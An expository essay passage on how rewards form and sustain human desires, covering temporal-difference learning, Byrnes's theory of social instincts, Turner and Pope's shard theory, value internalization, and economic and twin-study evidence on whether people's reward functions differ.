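Temporal-difference learning is the simplest candidate explanation. Suppose Ana hears the jingle of an ice-cream van and then eats an ice cream, which gives her a reward of 10. Her estimates of future reward for the jingle and for eating both start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and each update changes an estimate by half the prediction error.

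| Visit | Error at the jingle | New estimate for the jingle | Error on eating | New estimate for eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many visits | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

On the first visit, only the taste surprises her. On the second, the jingle leads to something she has begun to value, so her estimate for the jingle rises too. Although the jingle is only a noise, her estimate for it eventually reaches 9.

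The same rule can undo the desire. If the van keeps coming but is always sold out, the first disappointment produces an error of −9 and cuts the estimate to 4.5, and the second cuts it to 2.25. Yet some desires last much longer than the rewards that formed them. People keep tending a dead parent's garden, or work on a problem for years after the last encouraging result. An account of learned desires has to explain why these desires last when the love of the jingle would fade.

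### Two subsystems of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, wrote the essay on wireheading that describes an agent planning from its desires while a crude process edits them. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) locates the planning and the editing in two parts of the brain. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with random connections and learns everything within a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that supply the innate drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this division and explains that a learning machine can learn almost anything and that the steering subsystem determines what it has to learn.

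In Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025), a desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. Byrnes's examples are world peace and a nap. Learning never stops, and it removes any desire that no longer predicts reward. If Byrnes is right, Ana still wants to see her oldest friend because something in her brain still rewards it.

### How an inborn circuit could recognise a hurt friend

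The hypothalamus can detect hunger because it monitors the body. It cannot directly detect that a friend is hurt, because that is a learned idea, which the cortex stores as one unlabelled pattern among a vast number of others. Genes cannot specify which pattern will come to mean "friend" or "hurt" in a particular person's brain. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem and builds a solution from simpler cases, such as the fear of spiders.

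The brainstem has crude detectors for a few important sights, including things that skitter. The skittering detector fires at a harmless centipede and misses a spider that keeps still. When it fires, the body tenses. A second circuit, the short-term predictor, learns which thoughts accompany this reaction and can then trigger it by itself. This is why people tense up when told there is a spider behind them. The brainstem also forces attention onto the spider. Otherwise, a person who was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared might learn to fear the singer.

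Now suppose that Ana burns her hand in front of Ben. On Byrnes's account, Ben's brain goes through the following steps:

1. Ben has burned himself before. On those occasions a predictor learned to link the thought of pain with the displeasure that his own brainstem was registering.
2. Detectors for faces and voices respond to Ana. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a member of my own species".
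3. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns Ben's attention away from his own body. His thoughts are on Ana, so if he is thinking of pain, it is hers.
4. The predictor responds to the thought of pain as it always does and reports displeasure. Because the signal from step 2 is on, the steering subsystem treats the displeasure as someone else's.
5. Another setting marks Ana as a friend, so her displeasure gives Ben a negative reward. If the setting marked her as an enemy, it would give him a positive one.

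Ben's brainstem needs no concept of burns or friendship, because it only has to recognise displeasure, for which it already has a signal. Social instincts can therefore respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. For example, Ben's steering subsystem cannot use the fact that Ana is looking at a saxophone.

Ben will also be upset if Ana phones from a hospital abroad, where he cannot see her. Byrnes argues that for such concerns to last, just thinking about them has to produce real reward signals. If only the sight of a spider produced a negative reward, people would feel better when they closed their eyes, and would soon learn not to worry about spiders they can't see. If the thought of an unseen spider also produces a negative reward, they never learn this.

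### Sympathy reward and approval reward

The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns towards Ben or says hello. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about him. Ben therefore learns to want Ana to feel good about him in particular, as well as to feel good in general. Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four streams:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
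|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval reward: wanting them to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation reward: wanting to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward does not always lead to kindness. Ben can end his discomfort by helping Ana, but also by looking away or persuading himself that she is exaggerating. Byrnes finds this avoidance easier to explain than why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He proposes that approval reward is part of the answer, since it is pleasant to imagine others admiring one's compassion.

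This theory draws on existing research, but the way Byrnes combines that research is conjecture. A preprint of the sketch, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), lists work on visual detectors in the brainstem and on learning in the amygdala, among other things. Byrnes is very confident in the two subsystems, the detectors and the predictors, and somewhat less confident in the attention mechanism, but describes the specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Even the two subsystems are open to dispute, because many psychologists believe that evolution built more knowledge into the brain than this division allows.

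Experiments on rats offer some support for the proposed circuit. In one, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. In another, they freed trapped rats, but only those they were on friendly terms with. Byrnes concedes that neither result requires the circuit, since rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He has also found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, as the enemy setting would predict.

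In a discussion below Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes acknowledges that the neurons for the friend-or-enemy setting are not yet known. A reader objected that approval reward cannot explain how people began to punish those who break social norms, because punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that someone values honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment could begin with ordinary conflicts. If Beth argues for sushi when her sister Alice wants pizza, Alice comes to see her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from such conflicts that anger shows what a person cares about, and people can then win approval by getting angry at the right things. This reply depends on a mechanism that turns Beth from friend to enemy, and Byrnes has not worked out that mechanism in detail.

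The theory is also changing quickly. Byrnes used to think that people crave admiration from those they admire, and now thinks they crave it from anyone, such as a boss, with whom an encounter feels important. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading it. The theory predicts that people who are hard to excite, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion. This would be fairly easy to test, but Byrnes has not checked it.

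### Turner: reward shapes desires without becoming one

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the desires rewards create are usually not for reward itself. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) uses the example of going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, a step researchers call credit assignment. Those thoughts might have been that it would be fun to see everyone and that the pizza shop was nearby. Few of them were about reward, so the person becomes keener on seeing friends and eating pizza.

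Like Byrnes, Turner accepts that people can come to want reward itself if they were thinking about it when it arrived, but expects this desire to be weaker than other desires and to develop later.

A chess program's reward function both defines its task and gives it feedback. Turner thinks reward should be understood only as feedback, not as a measure of how good an outcome is.

This conflicts with a standard result in reinforcement learning, which guarantees that, under certain conditions, an algorithm will find the policy that collects the most reward. Turner points out that if this applied to people, and cocaine were extremely rewarding but available only on the other side of the world, its high value would spread back, step by step, to wherever a person was, and they would set off to get it. The guarantee fails in real life because it requires far more exploration than any living creature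 can safely do. People who have never tried cocaine have never had the reward that would make them want it.

A second objection is that training favours whatever collects the most reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training equally favours agents that seek anything that reliably comes with reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured reproductive success and produced animals that want sugar and warmth.

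Two of Turner's remarks limit the argument. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world, whereas people plan. Turner also guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the same as reward, that choice would make them reward-seekers by Turner's definition, at least about pizza. Turner doubts that they are the same, but the example suggests that people care much more about having the actual thing, beyond the pleasure it gives, for some goods than for others.

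### Pope: values as bargains among sub-agents

Turner credits many of these ideas to conversations with Quintin Pope, and together they developed an account of human values called shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions that formed through similar rewards in the past and is most active in similar situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers a reward that strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Many such occasions produce a "friendship" shard.

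Pope and Turner illustrate the process with a baby who likes apple juice. At first she has only a reflex to grab a pouch in front of her. Once she has a mental model of the room, she can turn round for a pouch behind her, and the juice rewards her for turning. Later she learns to plan, and her juice shard favours any plan that she expects to end in juice. It does not favour running a wire into her brain to stimulate her response to sugar, because thinking about doing that never helped her get juice before.

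A person's many shards have to settle on one plan. Pope therefore regards human values as the result of bargaining between many fairly simple sub-agents. Others have looked for one very complicated utility function. To illustrate the bargaining, Turner imagines a version of you who grew up with the inborn rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. The two of you could still get along by agreeing to fill some places with rabbits and others with spiders.

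This view explains some behaviour that would be odd if people had a single, settled ranking of what they want. For example, shoppers avoid the sweets aisle so as not to be tempted. If they ranked health above sweets, they could walk down the aisle and buy nothing. But if seeing sweets activates a shard that favours buying them, other shards can lead the shopper to avoid the aisle.

The theory is better at explaining such behaviour afterwards than at predicting it. It has no equation for how strongly a shard influences a decision. Pope and Turner found an experiment on pigeons that seems to contradict their explanation of the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it. They also say they do not know how the brain punishes someone with embarrassment for sending a drunken text message, since text messages did not exist when the brain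 evolved. This is another instance of the grounding problem, for which Byrnes has a proposal.

### A drug that simulates success

A mathematician who has spent years on a conjecture would probably refuse a drug that would make her feel she had proved it, even though the drug promises the reward without the work. This case resembles the Experience Machine, a philosophers' thought experiment about an entire simulated life.

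Turner's argument explains the refusal easily. Her past rewards strengthened thoughts about mathematics, so she wants a proof. She judges the drug by her current desires, and it wouldn't give her one. She may be more divided on Pope's view. The parts of her that care about the proof and her colleagues' respect would oppose the drug, but a part that longs for rest might favour it. She should then be more tempted at the end of a bad week than on the morning after a breakthrough.

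Her refusal is secure only until the first dose, which would raise her estimate of the drug's value and make her want more. People who refuse drugs for fear of addiction seem to understand this. Byrnes notes that some people go further and change their own rewards, such as by taking the medicine disulfiram for alcoholism, which makes drinking unpleasant.

Byrnes agrees with Turner that she would refuse, but thinks that her desire for the proof still depends on innate drives, probably curiosity and the drive to feel liked and admired. To bring this out, Byrnes varies the offer:

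- A drug that will lead her to a real and important discovery, and to real admiration for it, but not to a proof of this conjecture. Byrnes expects her to accept.
- A drug that gives her a false memory of having proved the conjecture. She refuses, because she has neither discovered anything nor impressed anyone.
- A drug that produces the same good feeling and nothing else. She refuses this as she would refuse cocaine.
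- A finished proof, given to her in secret, that she can publish as her own. Some people would accept. Others would get no satisfaction from admiration they had not earned.

These are guesses about what people would say. The first offer is the most informative, because the accounts could predict different answers to it. Another discovery would be a poor substitute if years of work have given the mathematician a desire for this particular proof, but nearly as good if she mainly wants discovery and admiration. Many mathematicians change problems when they get stuck, but many return to the old one.

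One critic of Byrnes instead concludes from the refusal that if people care about real outcomes, evolution or culture must have taught them to. The critic argues that an agent that learned only from its own rewards would start by wanting a button pressed because the button brings reward. As it became cleverer, it would notice the wire behind the button and want to control that. Byrnes answers that understanding the wire does not create a desire for it, just as nobody becomes addicted to a drug by studying its chemistry.

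### Whether innate drives keep shaping adult desires

Turner and Byrnes give similar accounts of how a desire forms, but they differ more on how it survives. Turner and Pope think that people tend to protect their established values. A person who loves dogs can foresee that a life of pure reward would contain less care for dogs, so they avoid becoming someone who would choose it. Byrnes puts more weight on continued learning. For example, a woman who has always loved jazz may become depressed, put on a record, feel nothing and not bother to try again. Her desire fades because it is no longer rewarded, although she had no wish to stop loving jazz.

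Byrnes's *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025) argues that when people work toward a reward that is years away, something must make the work feel worthwhile now, and that this is almost always approval reward. In his example, an eighteen-year-old takes a chemistry class in order to become a doctor fifteen years later. The student has never been a doctor, so can't have learned from experience that it is rewarding. But the student feels proud now, and tells people about the plan or imagines telling them. Similarly, someone who is saving for a car enjoys being the sort of person who saves.

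Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why people can want sweets but wish they did not. Most innate drives produce plain urges. The desires people endorse are roughly those that would impress friends and idols who could read their minds. Byrnes estimates that approval reward probably operates thousands of times a day, even when a person is alone. He lists shard theory among the explanations of human restraint that he considers wrong, vague or otherwise unsatisfying.

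The argument shows that distant goals need some support in the present, but it is less convincing about where that support comes from. The student may be proud of the chemistry class because she already wants to be a doctor, in which case the desire causes the pride rather than the reverse. An imagined admirer can also explain almost any choice in hindsight, and without a way to measure approval reward, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Byrnes acknowledges that sociopaths and unusually determined people rely less on approval when they plan, so approval may usually support long projects without being necessary for them.

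### Learning a caregiver's rewards

Children learn many of their values from adults who praise and scold them, and they keep some of these values after the adults have gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose in *Value Internalization* that the child learns to predict the caregiver's rewards and then uses the predictions as its own rewards. They tested the idea on simulated agents.

Each agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Every step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and a caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. An ordinary learning agent then stopped reaching the square almost at once, because steps were still penalized and the square no longer earned a reward. It lost its desire for the square just as Ana would lose hers for the jingle.

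A second kind of agent also trained a network to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. Its total reward was

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ the network's prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. This agent went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

An agent with a learned internal reward can also keep learning without its caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle, then tested them with five obstacles and no caregiver. Agents that learned from their internal reward did better than agents whose behaviour was frozen at the end of training, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's true rewards. Predicting the reward for a single action is easier than working out a whole route, so an agent can still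 predict rewards correctly in a new place where its old habits fail.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded one agent when a second agent reached its goal. The first agent had to move a boulder out of the second agent's way to make this possible. It kept helping after the caregiver left only if it had the internal reward.

The internal reward can also be wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal rewards rose after the caregiver left, while its visits to the green square declined. In one case it walked in loops that its faulty network scored highly. The human equivalent might be someone who learned as a child that adults like a clean plate, and who still finishes every meal as an adult, when nobody cares anymore. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner mention a related risk that a child praised by the caregiver for moving the boulder may conclude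 that moving boulders is the goal.

The simulations show that this mechanism is enough to make a desire outlast its reward, but not that children use it. The agents' values last partly because nothing corrects the network once the caregiver has gone, whereas a grown child continues to meet people who approve and disapprove. The learner in the model also cares about the caregiver's reactions from the start, so the model still needs something like Byrnes's innate social drives. It adds an explanation of how children with similar drives can learn such different values in different cultures.

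### Choosing one's own goals

In all these accounts, rewards come from the body or from other people. Gershman suggests that people can also choose their own reward functions. Once a person adopts a goal, reaching it gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. To choose a goal, they need some way to compare the possible ones.

Always choosing the goal with the highest value would be a mistake, because a person would repeat the easiest success forever. Gershman proposes that people prefer goals that will turn out better than they expect. The measure is the discounted sum of future prediction errors:

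U = the expected value of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

When we add the errors up, every estimate after the first cancels, in the same way that terms collapsed in Keramati and Gutkin's proof. The discounted rewards remain, and their expected sum is the true value V. So does the starting estimate, V̂, with a minus sign. If the estimates stay fixed while we do the sum, the result is

U = V − V̂

A mathematician might compare three goals:

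| Goal | True value V | Her estimate V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a familiar lemma again | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Solve a problem just beyond her | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Solve a hopeless problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She chooses the second. Once she has mastered it, her estimate rises to 0.6, U falls to 0, and she looks for something new.

If satisfaction depends on prediction errors, it should fade as people come to expect their good fortune. Consistent with this, a 1978 study found that lottery winners were not generally happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. In a more recent gambling experiment, people's moment-to-moment happiness closely followed their recent prediction errors.

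Other experiments suggest that people do set themselves arbitrary goals. Researchers asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, where some pencils were within easy reach and others required a jump. Most took an easy one, but children invited to make a game of it preferred to jump. Gershman proposes that they did so because jumping has a less certain result and so teaches them more about what they can do.

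The formula is hard to apply because the mathematician does not know V. If she did, she would correct her estimate and U would be zero. She has to guess where her estimates are too low, for instance from how quickly she has been improving. Gershman says the theory is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm and that new experiments are needed to show whether it predicts which goals people choose. The theory also gives little reason to prefer proving a theorem to setting a record for cleaning windows if both are equally achievable, so the candidate goals may still have to come from innate drives or other people.

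If Gershman is right, a person has a fixed rule for choosing goals but no fixed reward function over outcomes. The goals the rule selects depend on what the person has already learned to expect. Gershman concedes that one can always rewrite such a model as an ordinary one with a single reward function by including the person's estimates and current goal in the state, but the state then has to contain much of the person's mind. Some decisions, such as Gershman's example of having a baby, also change what a person finds rewarding altogether. If Ana has a baby, her current weights (3, 1, 1) may be a poor guide to what she will want next year.

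## What it means for two people to optimise different objectives

Ana, who gives food a weight of 3 and warmth and company a weight of 1 each, stayed in for a good meal. Ben, who gives company a weight of 3 and food and warmth a weight of 1 each, went out to see friends. Someone who saw only their choices could not be sure that their weights differed, because Ben could have gone out even with the same weights as Ana.

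### Five reasons why Ben might go out

For Ana, the meal alone has a reward of 7 and the supper with friends has a reward of 6. Ben might rank them the other way round for any of five reasons:

| Why Ben differs from Ana | His reward for staying in | His expected reward for going out | What would remove the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate weights: he was born less responsive to food and more responsive to company | 3 | 8 | The same inborn reward system |
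| Present needs: he has had a huge lunch and spent the day alone | 3 | 8 | The same lunch and the same company during the day |
| Learned desires: he has grown fond of these particular friends, which adds 2 points | 7 | 8 | The same experiences over many years |
| Beliefs: he wrongly thinks the friends are cooking a feast | 7 | 9 | The same information about supper |
| Options and skills: he can't cook, so his meal alone scores only 1 for food | 4 | 6 | The same cooking skills, or a delivered meal |

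Ben's weights could be innate or could come from his present needs. In the homeostatic formula, a person's weights depend on their deficits, so if Ben has eaten lunch and feels lonely, he can have the same weights for one evening that he might otherwise have for life. To tell these cases apart, he and Ana could spend a week eating the same meals and seeing the same number of people. If Ben still went out more afterwards, the cause would have to be more lasting, such as an innate weight or a higher set-point for company.

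Ben has a different reward function in the strict sense only if his innate weights or set-points differ from Ana's. If he has learned to love different people, his innate function may be the same as hers, but he is pursuing something else, and most people would say he has a different objective. If only his needs, beliefs or options differ, Ana would also go out in his position.

The distinction matters to a helper who can change people's circumstances but not their tastes. If Ben's innate weights differ from Ana's, the helper has to plan two different evenings. If he is only full and lonely, he should go out tonight, but the helper shouldn't assume he will want to go out tomorrow. If he wrongly expects a feast, the helper should tell him the truth, because the real supper would earn him 6 and he could have 7 at home. If he can't cook, the helper should help him eat well at home instead of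 arranging more invitations, because he would rather stay in with a decent meal.

Learned desires are harder to classify because, over a long enough period, changing someone's circumstances also changes their tastes. A helper cannot give Ana ten years of friendship by this evening, but if the helper invites her along every week, she may become as fond of the group as Ben is.

A small innate difference in what people find rewarding can also become a large difference in skills and learned desires by the age of thirty. A child who finds company slightly more rewarding than other children do will seek more of it, get better at conversation and make closer friends.

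### Stigler and Becker's case for identical tastes

Economists have a long-standing argument for looking at options and skills first. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that researchers should assume everyone has the same tastes. The title means "there is no disputing about tastes", and they wrote that one does not argue about tastes for the same reason that one does not argue about the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everybody and will still be there next year. People usually take the phrase to mean instead that tastes differ and argument is useless.

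Their method depends on separating what people buy from what they want. In their model, people do not want market goods for their own sake. They combine goods with time and skill to produce "commodities", such as the appreciation of music, and it is these that they enjoy:

U = U(Z₁, Z₂, …), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

The "shadow price" of a commodity, which has no price in a shop, is the money and time a particular person must spend to produce one more unit of it. Two people with the same utility function U can live very differently because they face different shadow prices.

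Stigler and Becker's main example is music. People who listen to good music often come to want more of it, which the economist Alfred Marshall treated as a change in taste. Stigler and Becker suggest that listening builds a skill, which they call consumption capital, that makes each later hour more productive. Suppose a beginner and an experienced listener have the same desire for appreciation, but a unit of it takes the beginner 60 minutes and the experienced listener 30. The beginner wants 2 units and listens for two hours. If halving the shadow price (here, the time per unit) raises the amount wanted to 5 units, the experienced listener spends two and a half hours on music. If it raises the amount only to 3 units, they spend an hour and a half. So listening time grows with experience only when demand is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to price.

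By contrast, each use of heroin produces euphoria but reduces the user's capacity to feel it later. Suppose a dose at first yields 10 units of euphoria and later only 5. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 now needs 1.6 doses, and so takes more of the drug while feeling less euphoria. Use rises like this only if demand for euphoria is inelastic. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes addiction to heroin, whereas people usually think that addiction makes demand inelastic. They predict that a tax would do little to reduce addicts' use of a harmful drug but would considerably reduce a devoted listener's use of music.

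They explain other apparent differences in taste in the same way. Older people adapt less to a changing society because they have fewer years to profit from new skills. Advertisements for jewellery persuade buyers that it supplies more prestige, without changing their desire for prestige.

Nobody can observe consumption capital directly. If the reward from an hour of music is a weight multiplied by a skill, then a weight of 4 with a skill of 1 leads to the same choices as a weight of 1 with a skill of 4. Stigler and Becker complain that economists use differences in taste as "a convenient crutch" when their analysis fails. But economists can invoke unmeasured skill just as easily, and an account that flexible can fit any behaviour. Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They also say that exposure to music increases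 demand only in some people, and that they would welcome an explanation of why "some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart".

Evidence other than people's choices can help show whether they differ in skill or in taste. If Ben takes music lessons and then listens as much as Ana, he lacked skill. If he learns to follow a fugue and is still bored, he probably has different tastes. Caplan (2003), in *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, argues that explanations based on preferences "explain everything and therefore nothing" only when no independent evidence constrains them, and that personality research now supplies such evidence. *Notes on Caplan (2003) on Personality Tests and the Five-Factor Model* reports that people in writing and the arts tend to score highly on openness to experience, one of five traits that personality questionnaires measure. A questionnaire score is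 separate from the behaviour it is meant to explain, but open people may also go to more concerts and so acquire more skill, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

### How much people differ within and between countries

The Global Preference Survey is the largest attempt to measure such differences directly. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports its results for 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together hold about 90% of the world's population. The researchers chose twelve questions because people's answers to them best predicted how the same people behaved in experiments with real money. For patience and risk, interviewers offered five choices in a row, adjusting each offer to the previous answer, to find the approximate point where the person was indifferent between the two options. The researchers scaled the sums to the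 median household income in each country.

| Trait | One of the questions | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | A payment today, or a larger one in 12 months? | 13.5% |
| Risk taking | A sure sum, or an even chance of a prize? | 9.0% |
| Positive reciprocity | How expensive a present for a stranger who helped you? | 12.0% |
| Negative reciprocity | How willing are you to take revenge for unjust treatment? | 7.0% |
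| Altruism | How much of an unexpected €1,000 would you donate? | 12.3% |
| Trust | Do other people have only the best intentions? | 8.2% |

About 90% of the variation therefore lies within countries. Two strangers from the same country differ almost as much, on average, as two strangers from anywhere in the world. Some of the variation within countries is noise, since people give different answers when asked again. On a very cautious assumption about this noise, Falk and colleagues calculate that the true share of variation between countries could be three times as high, or about 40% for patience. They are confident that this share does not exceed half.

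The answers also predict behaviour. Patient people are more likely to save and to have more education, while people who like risk are more likely to be self-employed and to smoke. These patterns hold in almost every country. They count against the view of Stigler and Becker, who wrote that they knew of no significant behaviour that differences in taste had helped to explain, and who were equally sceptical about time preference. However, the correlations do not establish causation, and education might make people more patient.

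The six traits may not all be differences in reward. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that trust is at least partly a belief. Patience may partly reflect need, because someone whose rent is due tomorrow has a good reason to take the smaller payment today, whatever their tastes. The survey adjusted its sums for typical income in each country but not for each person's income. People who rated themselves good at maths were also more patient and more willing to take risks, which could reflect skill in working out what an offer is worth. The survey shows that people choose differently when they face similar offers, but all five reasons that might apply to Ben could contribute to that result.

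### What twin studies add

Twin studies can show whether genes contribute to such differences. As *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* explains, identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, and both kinds grow up in the same home. If identical twins resemble each other more, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. Heritability is the share of variation in a population due to genetic differences. Doubling the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations gives a rough estimate of it.

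In a trust game, one player decides how much money to give another, who may return some of it. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*, a review of genes and social traits, reports that the amounts given by American twins had a correlation of 0.13 for identical pairs and 0.07 for fraternal pairs. The rough estimate of heritability is 2 × (0.13 − 0.07), or 12%, and a full statistical model gave 10%. For Swedish twins, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.01. The rough estimate is then 48%, which can't be right, because identical twins share all their genes and still had a correlation of only 0.25. The full model gave 20%, with a plausible range of 3% to 38%.

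Heritability is often higher for values, which researchers measure by asking people how important they find goals such as tradition, achievement or helping others. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, found significant estimates ranging from 24.5% to 85.7%. In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath studied 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Heritability was 34% for the choice between openness to change and conservation, and 49% for the choice between concern for others and personal success.

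Kandler and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent-Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, found that children resemble their parents in values mainly because they share genes, so upbringing seems to have less influence than one might expect. People differed in their values mainly because of experiences that family members do not share, such as having different friends or teachers. In twin studies, this category also tends to include chance and measurement error.

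This result is compatible with the idea that children internalise their caregivers' rewards, although it seems to contradict it. If every family in a country teaches its children not to steal, the teaching may be very effective but create no differences that a study within that country could detect. Siblings can also learn different things from the same parents. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner rely on the larger contrasts between cultures. They doubt that differences in the physical environment alone could explain why some people find spicy food painful and others find food without spice tasteless.

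Heritability is easy to misread because it is a ratio. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation in some value and differences in experience contribute 6, so heritability is 40%. If schools and homes become more alike, so that experience contributes only 1 unit, heritability rises to 80%, although no one's genes have changed. A love of sweetness that was entirely innate and identical in everyone would have a heritability of zero, because there would be no variation to explain.

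Heritable differences in behaviour also don't have to come from differences in reward. Ana might inherit a good ear, learn music easily and end up listening for hours. Twin researchers would correctly find that listening is heritable, and Stigler and Becker could still be right that her tastes are the same as Ben's.

### A gene that changes the preference for fat

Food provides better evidence of a difference in innate reward. The MC4R gene encodes a brain receptor that helps regulate appetite. *Divergent effects of central melanocortin signalling on fat and sucrose preference* (van der Klaauw, Keogh and colleagues, 2016) compared people without a working receptor with lean people and with people of similar weight.

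In the interview *An appetite for research*, Sadaf Farooqi, one of the researchers, says their test needed meals that differed in fat but looked and tasted the same. Oil floated to the top of spaghetti Bolognese, so they used chicken korma with rice, in versions with 20%, 40% and 60% fat. People without a working receptor ate about as much in total as the others but preferred the high-fat version much more strongly. When the team varied the sugar in otherwise identical food, the same people preferred the high-sugar version less strongly than the others did. Mice without the gene show both effects.

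This design rules out several other explanations. Everyone had the same options, and nobody could tell which korma was fattier, so neither different options nor beliefs about fat can explain the choice. The comparison with people of similar weight makes it unlikely that obesity itself was responsible. A general love of rich food would have increased the preference for sugar as well. The results look very much like the effect of a different pair of weights, higher for fat and lower for sugar.

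Researchers have not found such a clear case for social rewards. One candidate was the gene for the receptor of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. *No Association between Oxytocin Receptor (OXTR) Gene Polymorphisms* describes a test of nine variants of this gene in 684 Swedish twins, who played games in which they could give away real money or trust a partner with it. None of the variants was significantly associated with behaviour in either game, and an earlier finding about generosity did not replicate. Any innate differences in how rewarding people find company or generosity probably depend on many genes with small effects.

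### Appetite in depression

Some people with depression lose their appetite and others eat more than usual. Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, used the homeostatic model to explore how both patterns might arise. Their simulated agent starts with a nutrient level of 100 and a set-point of 200, and repeatedly chooses whether to eat. A parameter η scales the agent's perceived gap between the two levels, so the agent underestimates its deficit when η is below 1 and overestimates it when η is above 1.

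With η at 0.3, agents got less reward from each meal, ate less often and spent longer in deficit. With η above 1, each meal was more rewarding and agents returned to the set-point sooner. The set-point was 200 in every case. If some people with depression are like the agents with low η, their bodies need the same food as before, but they misjudge how much they lack. A helper could then help by serving meals at regular times instead of waiting for them to feel hungry.

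Uchida and colleagues point to a resemblance between their results and those of an earlier brain-imaging study. In that study, depressed people with a reduced appetite had less activity in the reward system and in the insula, a region that processes signals from the body, while people with an increased appetite had more activity in both. The resemblance makes the explanation plausible, but Uchida and colleagues did not fit the model to patients or test the explanation against what any patient ate.

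Agents also ate less if they chose more randomly or discounted the future more heavily. With only one need, changing η has the same effect on behaviour as changing how random the choices are. Multiplying all of Ana's weights by ten made no difference because she always takes the better option, but these agents only tend to take it, and do so more often when the difference in reward is larger. A small η shrinks every reward by the same factor, so the agent behaves as if its rewards were normal and its choices more random. Someone who saw only what the agent ate could not tell a change in what it finds rewarding from a change in how reliably it acts on its rewards. Measuring the size of the reward signals could distinguish the two, which is one reason to combine such models with brain imaging.

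### Miller's argument against learned values

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that genetic influence on values, even political and religious ones, is a problem for accounts that stress learning. He criticises Pope and Turner's shard theory, which he calls a relatively "blank slate" view because it assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out largely random. He makes three main objections.

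Nearly every value researchers can measure is partly heritable, including political values at about 40%. Heritability also often rises with age. For intelligence, it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thinks that if genes only set up a reward system before birth and learning did the rest, heritability should fall as people gain experience. Brain imaging also shows genetic influence on the structure of the whole cortex, not just the older regions that shard theory associates with reward.

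Byrnes replied that different innate reward functions, combined with learning, would produce the pattern Miller describes. For example, a girl might have a reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but never encounter such ideas during a sheltered childhood. As an adult she reads more and meets more people, so she comes across the ideas and adopts them. Her genes therefore influence her politics more at thirty than at ten. Byrnes also distinguishes the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which may be innate, from its detailed contents, which people learn. Genes cannot specify a liking for one brand of chocolate, but they may well affect taste or the sense of beauty.

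Pope replied that shard theory describes how genes can influence values and does not predict a particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. Miller answered that the theory still neglects evolutionary function. Evolutionary psychologists start by asking what problem a behaviour evolved to solve, and in Miller's view, researchers who label jealousy "learned" tend to stop asking that question.

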